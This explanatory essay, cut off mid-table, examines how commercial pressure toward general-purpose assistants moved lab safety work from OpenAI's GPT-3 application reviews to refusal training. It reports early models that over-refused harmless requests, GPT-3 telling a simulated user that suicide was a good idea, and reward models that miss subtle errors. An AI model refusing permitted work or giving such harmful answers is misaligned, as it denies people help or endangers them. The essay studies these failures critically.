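# How commercial pressure toward general-purpose AI has shaped where labs put their safety effort

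## Refusal policies, assurance for a specific use, and the claim that one displaced the other

A general-purpose assistant is an AI product that its maker offers for any task a user brings. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. These three companies belong to the small group of AI labs, which train the most capable general models. Specialist vendors instead sell AI for a stated use in one field, such as writing up a doctor's consultation or searching case law, and often build it on a lab's general model.

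A lab selling a general-purpose assistant has to decide which requests the assistant will refuse, whoever is asking, while a specialist vendor has to persuade a hospital or a law firm that its product is good enough for one job. One account of the years since 2020 holds that because labs wanted to sell one assistant to everybody, they put their safety effort into broad refusal policies and little of it into showing that a system is safe for any particular use. This account is plausible but hard to test, because it combines several claims and labs seldom publish how they divide their money and staff.

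### General products and general models

OpenAI's first commercial product, which went on limited release in June 2020, was an interface (API) that let other companies' software send text to the language model GPT-3 and get a continuation back. In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) contrasted the product with most AI systems, which serve one use-case, and invited customers to try it on "virtually any English language task". The business news site BloombergQuint likewise reported that companies usually tuned an AI system for one limited task, whereas OpenAI wanted other firms to build their products around its system. According to ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’*, OpenAI chose a commercial release both to control the tool's distribution and to fund its other research.

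Generality as a commercial strategy means selling one product to all customers and letting each decide what to use it for. Technical generality is the range of tasks a model can do competently. European law separates the two. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, counts a model as general-purpose if it can do many distinct tasks well, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". According to *Recital 97*, lawmakers based the definition on what the model can do because they wanted legal certainty.

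A lab with a general model can still sell a specific product. It could build its best model into a dosing calculator for hospital pharmacists and sell nothing else, and specialist vendors do something similar with models they license. A general-purpose assistant lacks an intended use, the purpose a maker claims for a product. The AI Act's term is "intended purpose", and its definition covers what the maker says in instructions, advertising and sales statements as well as in technical documents. A company therefore makes its product general or specific partly by what it tells customers.

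### Two kinds of safety work

A refusal policy is a set of rules, the same for all users, on which requests a model declines or answers only in part. The lab writes the rules, trains the model on examples of following them, and may add separate filters that screen requests and answers. The model may still help with something harmful, or it may over-refuse, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. So a lab needs two sets of test prompts, one the model should decline and one it should answer, and a change that improves the score on one set can easily worsen it on the other. A later method, safe completion, trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, instead of choosing between full help and refusal.

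A refusal policy shapes a model's answers whether or not the user has read any contract, while a usage policy sets contract terms on what customers may do with the model. OpenAI had a usage rule of this kind at the 2020 launch. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, said the company would not sell to organisations whose uses broke its ethics code, which prohibited spam (Fortune, 2020).

Domain-specific assurance is evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, by stated users, in a stated setting. The maker gathers this evidence before and after release. It first specifies what the product is for, who will operate it, and where. It then does a hazard analysis, listing the ways the product could hurt someone in that use and estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. A careful list includes what the AI Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the things people will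 predictably do against the instructions. Next, the maker tests the product with the intended users, preferably at their ordinary work. Based on the results, the instructions should exclude any patients or tasks that the evidence does not cover. After release, the maker monitors the product, collects reports of problems and corrects them.

All of this depends on the stated use. A probability of harm needs a denominator, as in harmful errors per thousand doses on adult wards, and nobody can know what to count until the use is specified. For this reason, some argue that nobody can assure a system that has no stated purpose.

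### One dosing question, two makers

Digoxin is a heart drug that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, and a toxic dose is not much larger than a helpful one. Suppose a 78-year-old woman weighs 60 kilograms and has a blood level of 1.8 milligrams per decilitre of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys slow down. What should her daily dose be?

Clinicians often start with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clear of creatinine in a minute:

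clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for a woman

For this patient, that gives 62 × 60 ÷ 129.6 × 0.85, or about 24 millilitres a minute. This is roughly a quarter of a healthy young adult's figure, so she needs a low dose.

A company that sells a dosing tool to hospitals might define its use as suggesting digoxin doses for adult inpatients to a doctor or pharmacist, who makes the final decision. Getting the formula right is easier than analyzing the hazards, which include bad inputs and misplaced trust in the tool. If a nurse enters a patient's weight as 132 when that is her weight in pounds, the tool reads it as kilograms, overestimates her creatinine clearance at about 54 mL/min, and suggests too high a dose. The tool might also use a creatinine result from last week for a patient whose kidneys are failing today. Amiodarone and some other heart drugs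 raise the level of digoxin in the blood, so the tool must have a list of the patient's other medications. And a tired doctor may accept a wrong suggestion because the last fifty were right. To show that the tool is safe enough, the company would have doctors and pharmacists like those who will use it work through realistic cases with and without it, including cases where the tool is wrong, and count the dosing errors in both conditions. If the company tested no children and no patients on dialysis, the tool should give no dose for them. Once hospitals were using the tool, the company would track blood levels, overridden suggestions and reported incidents, and repeat some of the testing whenever it changed the underlying model.

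When someone types the same question into a general-purpose assistant, the lab does not know who is asking. It could be a hospital pharmacist checking a calculation, a nursing student, a daughter sorting her mother's pills, a crime novelist, or a person who means to take an overdose. The lab needs to know who sends questions like this, in what proportions, and what the worst of them could do with an answer. To defend a refusal policy, it needs to show that the model declines the requests the policy forbids, answers those it permits, and still does both when users reword the question or lie about who they are.

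None of that evidence requires anyone to know the right dose. A model could get perfect refusal scores and still be wrong about digoxin every time it answers. The dose tool, in turn, could pass every trial on the ward without its maker ever studying how a member of the public might get it to state a lethal dose, because the hospital login keeps the public out. Refusal work addresses a problem that open access creates, and a lab that skipped it would be negligent.

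Both products may even decline the same question about a four-year-old. The dose tool declines because its maker never tested it on children, so the refusal shows where the evidence ends. The assistant declines because the lab judged that class of request risky for everybody, and the refusal doesn't indicate how well the model would have done.

A lab can have refusal policies and also provide assurance for a specific use. For example, it could verify that a user is a pharmacist, test the assistant's dosing advice with pharmacists, and publish the result alongside its refusal scores. So if refusal displaced assurance, it was because of what the companies chose or could afford.

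### Four claims inside one

The account breaks into parts that evidence can bear on separately:

1. Commercial pressure favoured generality: the labs sold one assistant for every purpose because that promised more business than a set of products with stated uses.
2. Refusal work grew.
3. Domain-specific assurance shrank, or never grew.
4. The commercial push for generality caused both the growth of refusal work and the weakness of assurance.

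Growth in refusal work doesn't by itself show that it displaced assurance, because both might have grown. The claims that assurance shrank and that it never grew also need different evidence. To show that it shrank, one has to find an earlier time when labs did more of it. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's early practice of use-case review, which meant approving each customer's application before it went live. The claim that assurance never grew requires a standard for how much to expect, which the specialist vendors can supply.

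The hardest part of the claim to establish is causation. Staff time and release dates are finite, so work on refusals could have crowded out work on assurance. Or refusals could have substituted for assurance, since a lab whose model sends every dosing question to a pharmacist has less need to find out whether the model gets doses right. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three corporate incentives for safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product. Its example of usefulness is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes a model more helpful and less likely to offend. An improvement like that helps sell the model to every customer, while a trial of dosing advice helps sell it to hospitals.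 This is a reason to expect that refusals displaced assurance, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Specialist vendors also face commercial pressure, and they often build on the same models. If they do the assurance that labs leave out, the gap seems to come more from making general-purpose products than from commercial pressure itself. Medical vendors are difficult to use as a test of this because regulators require evidence from many of them. Legal vendors face no equivalent of medical-device review, so their testing is better evidence of what customers alone can get a company to do.

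Other explanations could produce the same record without any commercial push for generality:

- Technical progress made general products the sensible choice for anyone, since even the 2020 models did many jobs about as well as specialised systems, by BloombergQuint's account.
- The labs set out to build general intelligence, and a general assistant is what that ambition looks like partway.
- Concern about catastrophe drew safety researchers to large-scale risks whatever the company sold, and Delaney and colleagues note that all three leading labs had reducing such risks among their founding motives.
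- Avoidance of liability gave labs a reason to claim no particular use, because, on one reading of the AI Act in CEE Legal Matters, most of the responsibility then moves from the provider to the user.

The explanations overlap. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, commits the company to balancing stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the core business plan as building AI that improves itself, and thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If Mowshowitz is right about the plan, Anthropic's scientific ambition and its pursuit of revenue are nearly the same thing, and there may be no clear answer to which of them favoured a general product.

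### What outsiders can observe

Much of the relevant record is public. Refusal and usage policies show which rules a lab adopted and when. A system card, the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, shows which tests the lab thought worth reporting. Many labs also publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out their rules for testing and containing catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Other sources include research papers and product terms, which show which uses a lab takes responsibility for and which it disclaims. But all these sources record a lab's output, not the effort behind it. A new chapter in a system card may have taken one person a week or a large team half a year.

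Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and they warn that this method misses unpublished work. They also counted only research on large-scale misuse and accidents, so they would have excluded a study of whether nurses can rely on a model's dosing advice. The absence of such studies from their count is therefore no evidence that the labs did none.

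Little is public about how labs divide their safety budgets and staff among topics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside the labs and provides a few internal figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. That figure covers one week at one company and doesn't break safety work down by topic. Anthropic also cautioned, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that the share is a poor measure of total effort because safety research does not usually need computing power on the scale of frontier training.

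OpenAI has put the computing overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. 赵, in *“AI安全”的市场意义*, explains that this is 20% of the computing that runs the monitored models, not of OpenAI's total. Company-wide totals are easier to find. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Nobody can work out from that total how much was spent on refusals or on health.

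Better disclosure would be of limited help. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that labs regularly report their compute by use, with safety research as one category, and that outside auditors check the reports. A bioweapons test and a dosing trial would still both be counted as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also found the boundaries too fuzzy to perfectly sort work that improves capabilities from work that does not. A lab that grades its model's medical answers could reasonably call the exercise safety, capabilities or product development. Compute is also the wrong unit for measuring much of domain-specific assurance. Watching forty pharmacists use a dose tool for three months takes almost no compute, but it does require salaries,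 ethics approval and a willing hospital.

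## 2020–2022: OpenAI approves GPT-3 applications one by one, then stops

OpenAI's use-case review is the most likely sign that labs once did more domain-specific assurance. It began in 2020 and lasted a little over two years. During that time, the company knew what its customers planned to build, who it was for, and what limits it would have. OpenAI stopped collecting that information in November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT.

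### What developers had to tell OpenAI

Getting access to GPT-3 let a developer experiment. Releasing an application required a second approval, which OpenAI called the production review. In an FAQ that it last updated in September 2020, OpenAI listed the questions its reviewers considered:

- Does OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to address misuse?
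- Who are the end users?

OpenAI singled out open-endedness as a key factor. It considered an application open-ended if users could easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked, and it thought such applications especially easy to misuse. It favoured constraints such as having a person check the output, restricting who could use the application, limiting it to certain topics, or capping the length of inputs and outputs. Filtering the text and monitoring use also helped.

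On its review form, since withdrawn, OpenAI asked developers for a description of at most five lines, their type of customers, and the length limits on inputs and outputs. Developers also had to send a video demonstration of at most two minutes per feature and try at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input in it. OpenAI typically replied within two business days, which is enough time to read a form and watch a video but not to test a product. The form's instructions included nothing about accuracy figures or user trials.

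In the same 2020 post, OpenAI wrote that the API "has pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology". This directly supports the idea that selling the technology encouraged OpenAI to make it more general, although the company had set out to build general intelligence before it had anything to sell. Yet OpenAI also required each customer to name a particular use, so a lab could evidently sell a general model and still review what people did with it, at least on a small scale. By late September 2020, the API had already received tens of thousands of applications, according to OpenAI's announcement that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

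### A leaflet bot and an open-ended chatbot

If a hospital had applied to use GPT-3 for a bot that answered patients' questions from the hospital's own leaflets, and a start-up had applied to use it for a companion that would chat about anything, OpenAI would have quickly told the two apart by their answers to its questions.

| Question | Leaflet bot | Open-ended chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Supported use? | Probably, unless reviewers saw it as giving medical advice | Only in rare cases |
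| How open-ended? | Short answers, drawn only from the leaflets | Any topic, for as long as the user likes |
| How risky? | A wrong answer about medicines could injure a patient | It could encourage self-harm, insult people or give medical advice |
| Plan for misuse? | Decline other topics, filter the text, have staff read the logs | Filter the text and hope the filter covers every topic |
| End users? | One hospital's patients | Anyone, including children |

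In *Exploring GPT-3*, a Packt guide for developers, Tingiris (2021) advised readers to study OpenAI's guidelines before putting much time into an app, because OpenAI decided case by case which apps to approve. The book's sample app, which closely resembles the leaflet bot, answers only from a file that its developer supplies. Tingiris concluded that it fell under what the guidelines called "almost-always approvable".

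A companion chatbot would have struggled to get OpenAI's approval. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a staff member called open-ended chatbots a disallowed use. Another participant then quoted slightly softer guidelines, which said OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots if the developer had extremely strong controls on their topics. The same condition applied to general friendship bots. A reply in another thread, *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, listed the reasons for these restrictions: users becoming attached, misuse, and conversations drifting into medical or legal advice. OpenAI enforced the restrictions in September 2021, when it shut down Samantha, a GPT-3 chatbot by the developer Jason Rohrer. NDTV (2021) reported that Rohrer accused the company of callousness and urged others to stop using the API.

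The leaflet bot's main hazard is a different one, that it will leave out an important exception. A leaflet might tell patients to stop a blood thinner five days before surgery, but tell those with a mechanical heart valve to phone the clinic first. If the bot left out the exception, a patient with such a valve could have a stroke, even though the answer stayed on topic and contained nothing a content filter would catch. A tight cap on length even makes the omission more likely. To find out how often this happens, the hospital would have to ask the bot several hundred realistic questions and have pharmacists mark the answers, which none of OpenAI's five questions required.

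### Medicine and law

OpenAI mostly kept GPT-3 applications out of medicine. In October 2020, *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, quoted OpenAI's guidelines: healthcare was "high stakes" because people rely on medical information for life-or-death decisions, and diagnosis was an unsupported use. When a small leukaemia association described its plans in the forum thread *GPT-3 Leukemia Information Assistant*, a staff member replied that OpenAI did not allow apps that gave medical advice or claimed to diagnose. The association said its assistant was only a proof of concept. Another developer took the guidelines to mean that OpenAI would probably not approve any app that discussed medical conditions.

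Less is known about how OpenAI treated legal applications. The forum reply on open-ended chatbots listed legal advice, along with medical advice, as a high-stakes domain, and the developer who started the *Safety guidance* thread had understood that legal, medical and financial advice were all off limits. Neither quoted a rule on searching case law or drafting contracts, so it's hard to say how OpenAI would have treated a legal research tool.

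OpenAI seems to have left some room for exceptions. One participant in *Safety guidance* recalled reading in the documentation that OpenAI was interested in exploring risky uses if domain experts, such as mental health professionals, took part. This could have been the start of domain-specific assurance. But when the developer asked what test environments OpenAI had in mind and what would count as success, the next staff reply was about constraining a chatbot to prevent harmful or "spammy" conversations.

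OpenAI did approve at least one health-related app. In *GPT3 powered decision assistant*, someone asked the developers how they had got approval for what looked like health advice, including a claim that intermittent fasting lowers the risk of heart disease. They answered that they had built in safety measures before applying, then added what OpenAI's safety specialist wanted in the prompt. Later they limited the app to text with the content filter's safest rating. Such a filter checks for offensive or sensitive language, not whether health claims are true. The specialist may also have asked about the evidence, but the developers didn't mention it in this one short account.

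The medical testing from this period was done outside OpenAI. Riera and colleagues, a team of doctors and engineers at the healthcare technology company Nabla, tried GPT-3 on six kinds of task, from booking appointments to diagnosis. The model failed to apply a patient's 6 p.m. constraint and proposed 7 p.m. Given a table of insurance benefits, it found the $10 charge for an X-ray but couldn't add the charges for several exams. It missed a pulmonary embolism, and in a test of mental health support it told the user that suicide was a good idea. Nabla published examples rather than error rates, but the failures were serious enough to justify OpenAI's exclusion of medical advice without a full clinical trial.

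The review had the first steps of domain-specific assurance. A developer had to specify a use, name the users and set limits, and OpenAI could watch what happened after release. OpenAI also defined safety broadly enough to include wrong answers, since the definition Tingiris quoted listed illness and misinformation among the harms. In the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a staff member copied a list of risks from OpenAI's documentation. The first was false information on health or safety, such as a wrong answer to someone asking whether they were having a medical emergency. But as far as the form and the developers' accounts show, OpenAI did not require evidence that an approved product gave good answers in its own field. The review mostly screened for misuse and harmful text. One developer in the same thread suspected that part of it was public relations, because the ban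 on romantic chatbots applied even to characters in a game.

### How the review ended

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) goes back to February 2021. On 26 February that year, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. It added detailed case-by-case requirements on 12 March and information on code generation in August.

That November, OpenAI's emphasis shifted from use cases toward content. On the 15th it added a section on content to its "Use case guidelines" and renamed them "Usage guidelines". Three days later it ended the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live, but it also published nine categories of content that customers could not knowingly generate, including hate, self-harm, spam and malware. It said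 it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. Such rules apply to a poetry app and a hospital bot alike, and in that respect they resemble a refusal policy more than a use-case review.

OpenAI reorganised the guidelines twice in the first half of 2022, first around "App Review" and then, in June, into categories of applications with requirements for each. On 25 October it began letting developers launch once they had submitted an application, without waiting for approval, provided they followed the rules. On 9 November it dropped registration and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers welcomed an end to long delays, though one worried about spending months on an app only to learn that they had misunderstood the rules. Another called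 the new arrangement "a sort of self-assessment".

OpenAI then released ChatGPT on 30 November. It was an open-ended chatbot for the general public, the kind of application OpenAI had told its customers was too risky for almost any of them to launch. Part of the old rule remains at Databricks, which offers OpenAI's models through its platform. Its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* still require chat applications to be "grounded or topical", with no unrestricted access to the model.

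OpenAI stopped reviewing applications before it released ChatGPT, according to the changelog, so ChatGPT's success cannot have been the cause. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, from March 2023, lists the end of the review among changes that followed six months of customer feedback, and some press coverage treated it as new.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main explanation was that its safeguards had improved. A spokesperson told TechCrunch (2023) that monitoring was now much better and that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". OpenAI would instead watch apps' traffic and investigate any that looked problematic. The high approval rate may mean that the review had little to catch, but it may also mean that developers read the guidelines first and didn't submit, or even build, apps that OpenAI would reject.

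OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, such as political disinformation, but much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Reviewing a developer's plan is a poor way to find such misuse, because people who intend it can leave it out of the application, and an honest developer may not foresee what end users will type.

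One finding counts against the old review. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading texts by hand. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation and saw that the caps "had little effect on policy violations". It came to think that short posts, which can amplify misleading content, might be the greater danger. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how small the effect was. The result also doesn't bear on topic limits or human checking, which address other hazards. In the pilot, OpenAI worked with a small number of customers on one kind of use to find the conditions under which it could safely allow that use, which is closer to assurance than anything on the review form.

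OpenAI also had commercial reasons to end the waitlist. In the same post, it said it wanted safety requirements that worked while "minimizing excessive friction" for developers. In August 2021, the Israeli company AI21 Labs had opened its own language model to all developers, writing in its press release that "unlike OpenAI's GPT-3, this approach is open to everyone". OpenAI ended its waitlist three months later. The timing suggests that competition may have played a part, but OpenAI credited its safeguards and did not mention competitors. TechCrunch noted that automation would let OpenAI approve more apps with less staff time, and that the company was under growing pressure to turn a profit. OpenAI reportedly expected $200 million in revenue for 2023, after investors had put in more than $1 billion.

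OpenAI had also found that some safety work made its product easier to sell. Developers greatly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, although the research behind it did not begin as a commercial project. OpenAI acknowledged that safety and profit would not always coincide, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate. It promised to invest in safety even when doing so reduced sales.

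OpenAI's new safety measurements were not tied to particular uses. *Lessons learned* criticised academic safety benchmarks for, among other things, ignoring "the specifics of use and context", but the replacements it described were measures of toxic language and classifiers that detect banned content, such as hate speech or material on self-harm. Both can run on any customer's text, and neither would detect the missing sentence about heart valves.

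The end of the review therefore provides limited support for the claim that assurance shrank. OpenAI stopped collecting the statements of intended use that assurance starts from, but there is little sign that it had used them to gather evidence of safety in particular fields.

### Other companies

Other companies also reviewed applications. In June 2022, OpenAI issued a joint statement with AI21 Labs and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. The statement, *Best practices for deploying language models*, lists "application approval prior to production access" among the ways a provider might enforce its rules, and recommends that providers specify domains needing extra scrutiny. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied quotations supporting it. OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval less than five months later.

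Cohere's review was much like OpenAI's. Cohere's undated *Usage Guidelines* required every developer to outline a use case and get Cohere's approval. Cohere encouraged developers to document the potential harms of their applications, but its list of forbidden uses mostly covers misuse such as fraud, harassment and political manipulation. AI21 Labs capped how much text people could generate in its 2021 open beta and manually reviewed every request for a custom model, which developers needed to serve users on a large scale. In separate, undated guidelines, AI21 Labs let developers go live "without any additional approval" if they followed its rules. One rule required every prompt to contain at least 60 characters written by the developer rather than the user, a crude way to keep developers from offering the bare model.

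Google Cloud reviewed its own AI products and the custom systems it considered building for clients, whereas OpenAI reviewed outside developers' apps. According to *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020), a review might lead Google to offer a product for one specific use instead of a general-purpose API. For face recognition, Google released a narrow service that recognised celebrities. In October 2020 a committee of about 20 people unanimously rejected a financial firm's credit-scoring project, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2021). They reasoned that a system trained on past lending data could repeat past discrimination, and suspended all deals related to creditworthiness until research on bias had caught up. Google had expected credit-scoring systems to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. The committee had traced a particular harm to a particular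 use, as a hazard analysis should, and turned down revenue as a result. But like OpenAI's exclusion of medical advice, the decision produced no evidence about how to score credit safely.

Anthropic had no product on general sale in these years. It tested its model with selected companies, including Notion and DuckDuckGo, before the wider launch announced in *Introducing Claude* (2023). While its API was still in closed beta, a support page told business customers that safety was a shared responsibility and that "committed partners are a second line of defense". By September 2023, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) did not generally require the company to approve each application. Instead, a business that used Claude to give consumers medical, legal or financial advice needed a qualified professional to review the content before it reached them, and the business was responsible for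 its accuracy.

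## 2022–2023: Refusal becomes the main safeguard of the general assistant

After OpenAI stopped reviewing applications in November 2022, it needed safeguards that did not depend on knowing what a customer was building. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had spent that year training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and the same method could teach a model which requests to decline. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it relied on this training more than on anything else to shape what the model would say.

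### How a lab trains a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it will continue almost anything. If someone asks how many paracetamol tablets are lethal, it may give a number, or it may write several more questions in the same style. To make it decline some requests, a lab typically does the following:

1. The lab lists the content it doesn't want the model to produce, such as advice on self-harm or instructions for making weapons.
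2. It gathers requests that touch on the list and has the model write two or more answers to each. People, or another AI model, judge which answer is better under the rules.
3. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements as a score.
4. It adjusts the first model by reinforcement learning. The model answers a large number of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.
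5. It adds a separate filter, which checks users' requests, the model's answers, or both.

The scores translate into probabilities. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this formula for the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, where r is the reward model's score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

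If a refusal scores 2 and an answer that gives the lethal amount scores 0, the reward model predicts that judges would prefer the refusal about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward refusing. To keep training stable, Bai and colleagues subtracted a small penalty from the reward when the assistant drifted far from its starting point.

A judge can see at a glance whether a model has refused to give a digoxin dose, but has to look the dose up to find out whether it is right. A wrong dose in a confident, well-written answer is therefore easy to miss. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. The researchers warned that this kind of training stops penalising a model's errors once they become subtle enough.

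### Three papers from 2022

OpenAI built InstructGPT to make GPT-3 do what users asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following an instruction helpfully and safely. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and then rank four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Judges preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

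InstructGPT had no refusal training. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. They planned to work on refusals later and expected difficulty, because whether text is harmful depends on where someone uses it. Early in the project, they had asked contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but they gave this up because it took too much guessing about how people would use the text. Contractors instead recorded details such as whether an output was sexual or violent, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. OpenAI's rules for customers also shifted from use cases toward content, in November 2021.

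To start training the first InstructGPT models, contractors wrote sample prompts based on the use cases people had described in their applications to OpenAI's waitlist. OpenAI used those descriptions to make one model better at many tasks. The InstructGPT paper reports no test of whether the model was safe for any of the uses described.

Anthropic's April 2022 paper covered refusals. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and to find out whether this would make the model less capable. Some crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The larger trained models did as well as or better than models without this training on most standard tests, but many early versions were overcautious. They reacted to anything remotely sensitive in the same exaggerated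 way, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues explained this by noting that "I can't answer that" probably scores very well for harmlessness, and that a model only has to recognise harmful requests to use it well, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Their data collection made the problem worse because crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but got little guidance on what a good response to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

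In December 2022, Anthropic returned to the problem of evasive refusals with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train an assistant that explained its objections when it declined and never gave evasive answers. The researchers also wanted to find out whether AI could help supervise AI, to make the rules easy to inspect, and to be able to change them without collecting new human judgements. They wrote roughly ten principles. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. In one example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then rewrites its answer to say that the hacking would be an invasion of privacy. After training the model on the rewritten answers, the researchers had an AI model choose which of two answers fitted a principle better, and used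 these choices in place of human judgements of harm. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than earlier ones that were equally helpful, although Anthropic had told them to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless.

In a footnote, Bai and colleagues wrote that developers should adapt a model's principles to its intended use and location. A hospital's version could have different rules from a school's. But their own experiment used a single set of principles for a general-purpose assistant.

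### What OpenAI measured in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes a more elaborate version of the five steps. Contractors rewarded the model for refusing some classes of prompt and for responding appropriately to sensitive ones, such as requests for medical or legal advice. The early model became too cautious, as Anthropic's had. In an example from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it declined to tell someone where to find cheap cigarettes because cigarettes were harmful.

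To make GPT-4 more precise about when to refuse, OpenAI had GPT-4 itself classify answers using a written rubric. The classes included refusals in the desired style, evasive refusals, disallowed content, and safe answers. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. It also had its models rewrite disallowed requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, and trained GPT-4 not to refuse those.

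OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On sensitive requests, including those about medical advice and self-harm, GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often. OpenAI chose test prompts meant to elicit bad answers, so neither figure measures how often the models failed in ordinary use.

The medical result is about following policy, and it's unclear how much correctness counted. The sample rubric in the system card covers whether a message is a refusal, gives reasons, or contains harmful content, but not whether it is accurate. OpenAI worked on accuracy separately. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, and 75% on a medical self-assessment exam, up from 53%. These results are useful, but they aren't tied to a particular user or setting. OpenAI came closer to domain-specific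 assurance when it had more than 50 outside experts, including people from healthcare and law, probe the model. That was an exploratory search for risks, and OpenAI said it was not a comprehensive evaluation.

OpenAI advised "great care" in high-stakes uses, which could mean having a person review the output, giving the model extra context, or not using it at all, depending on the application. According to the system card, OpenAI's usage policies also prohibited using its models to offer legal or health advice. Yet OpenAI was training the same model to respond well to requests for such advice.

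OpenAI acknowledged the limits of refusals. It wrote that its assessment of harmful content ignored the context of use, so it had concentrated on content that could do harm in any context. It also warned that refusals "can impact all uses of the model". For example, "I will kill you" is unacceptable from a children's chatbot but may be fine in a story. In the system card, OpenAI encouraged developers of language models to design evaluations around their users and the specific use.

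### Why refusal suits a general product

Refusal training costs a lab about the same no matter how many uses customers find for its model. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, though this leaves out the contractors' pay. Refusals need extra data and rubrics, but the cost grows with the number of content categories, and a lab can apply the same category to every customer. If a new customer builds a tool for vets, for example, the model has already been trained on the rules for self-harm and weapons.

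Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab spends $20 million on refusals and its customers use the product in 10,000 different ways. That is $2,000 per use, and the figure falls with each new one. Studying each use separately, at $200,000 per study, would cost $2 billion. No lab would do that for a product whose selling point is that customers can use it for anything.

But a lab wouldn't have to study all 10,000. Health questions are an obvious place to start, and ten studies at the same price would cost $2 million. The low cost of refusals explains why labs adopted them for everything else, but not why a lab wouldn't study the few uses where a wrong answer can kill someone.

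### A thousand questions about overdoses

Refusal works less well when people who need an answer and people who will misuse it can ask in the same words. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant how much of a common medicine counts as an overdose. Ten intend to harm themselves or someone else. The other 990 are nurses, worried parents, students and others, and the model has no way to distinguish the two groups.

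| What the assistant does | Dangerous questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 990 |
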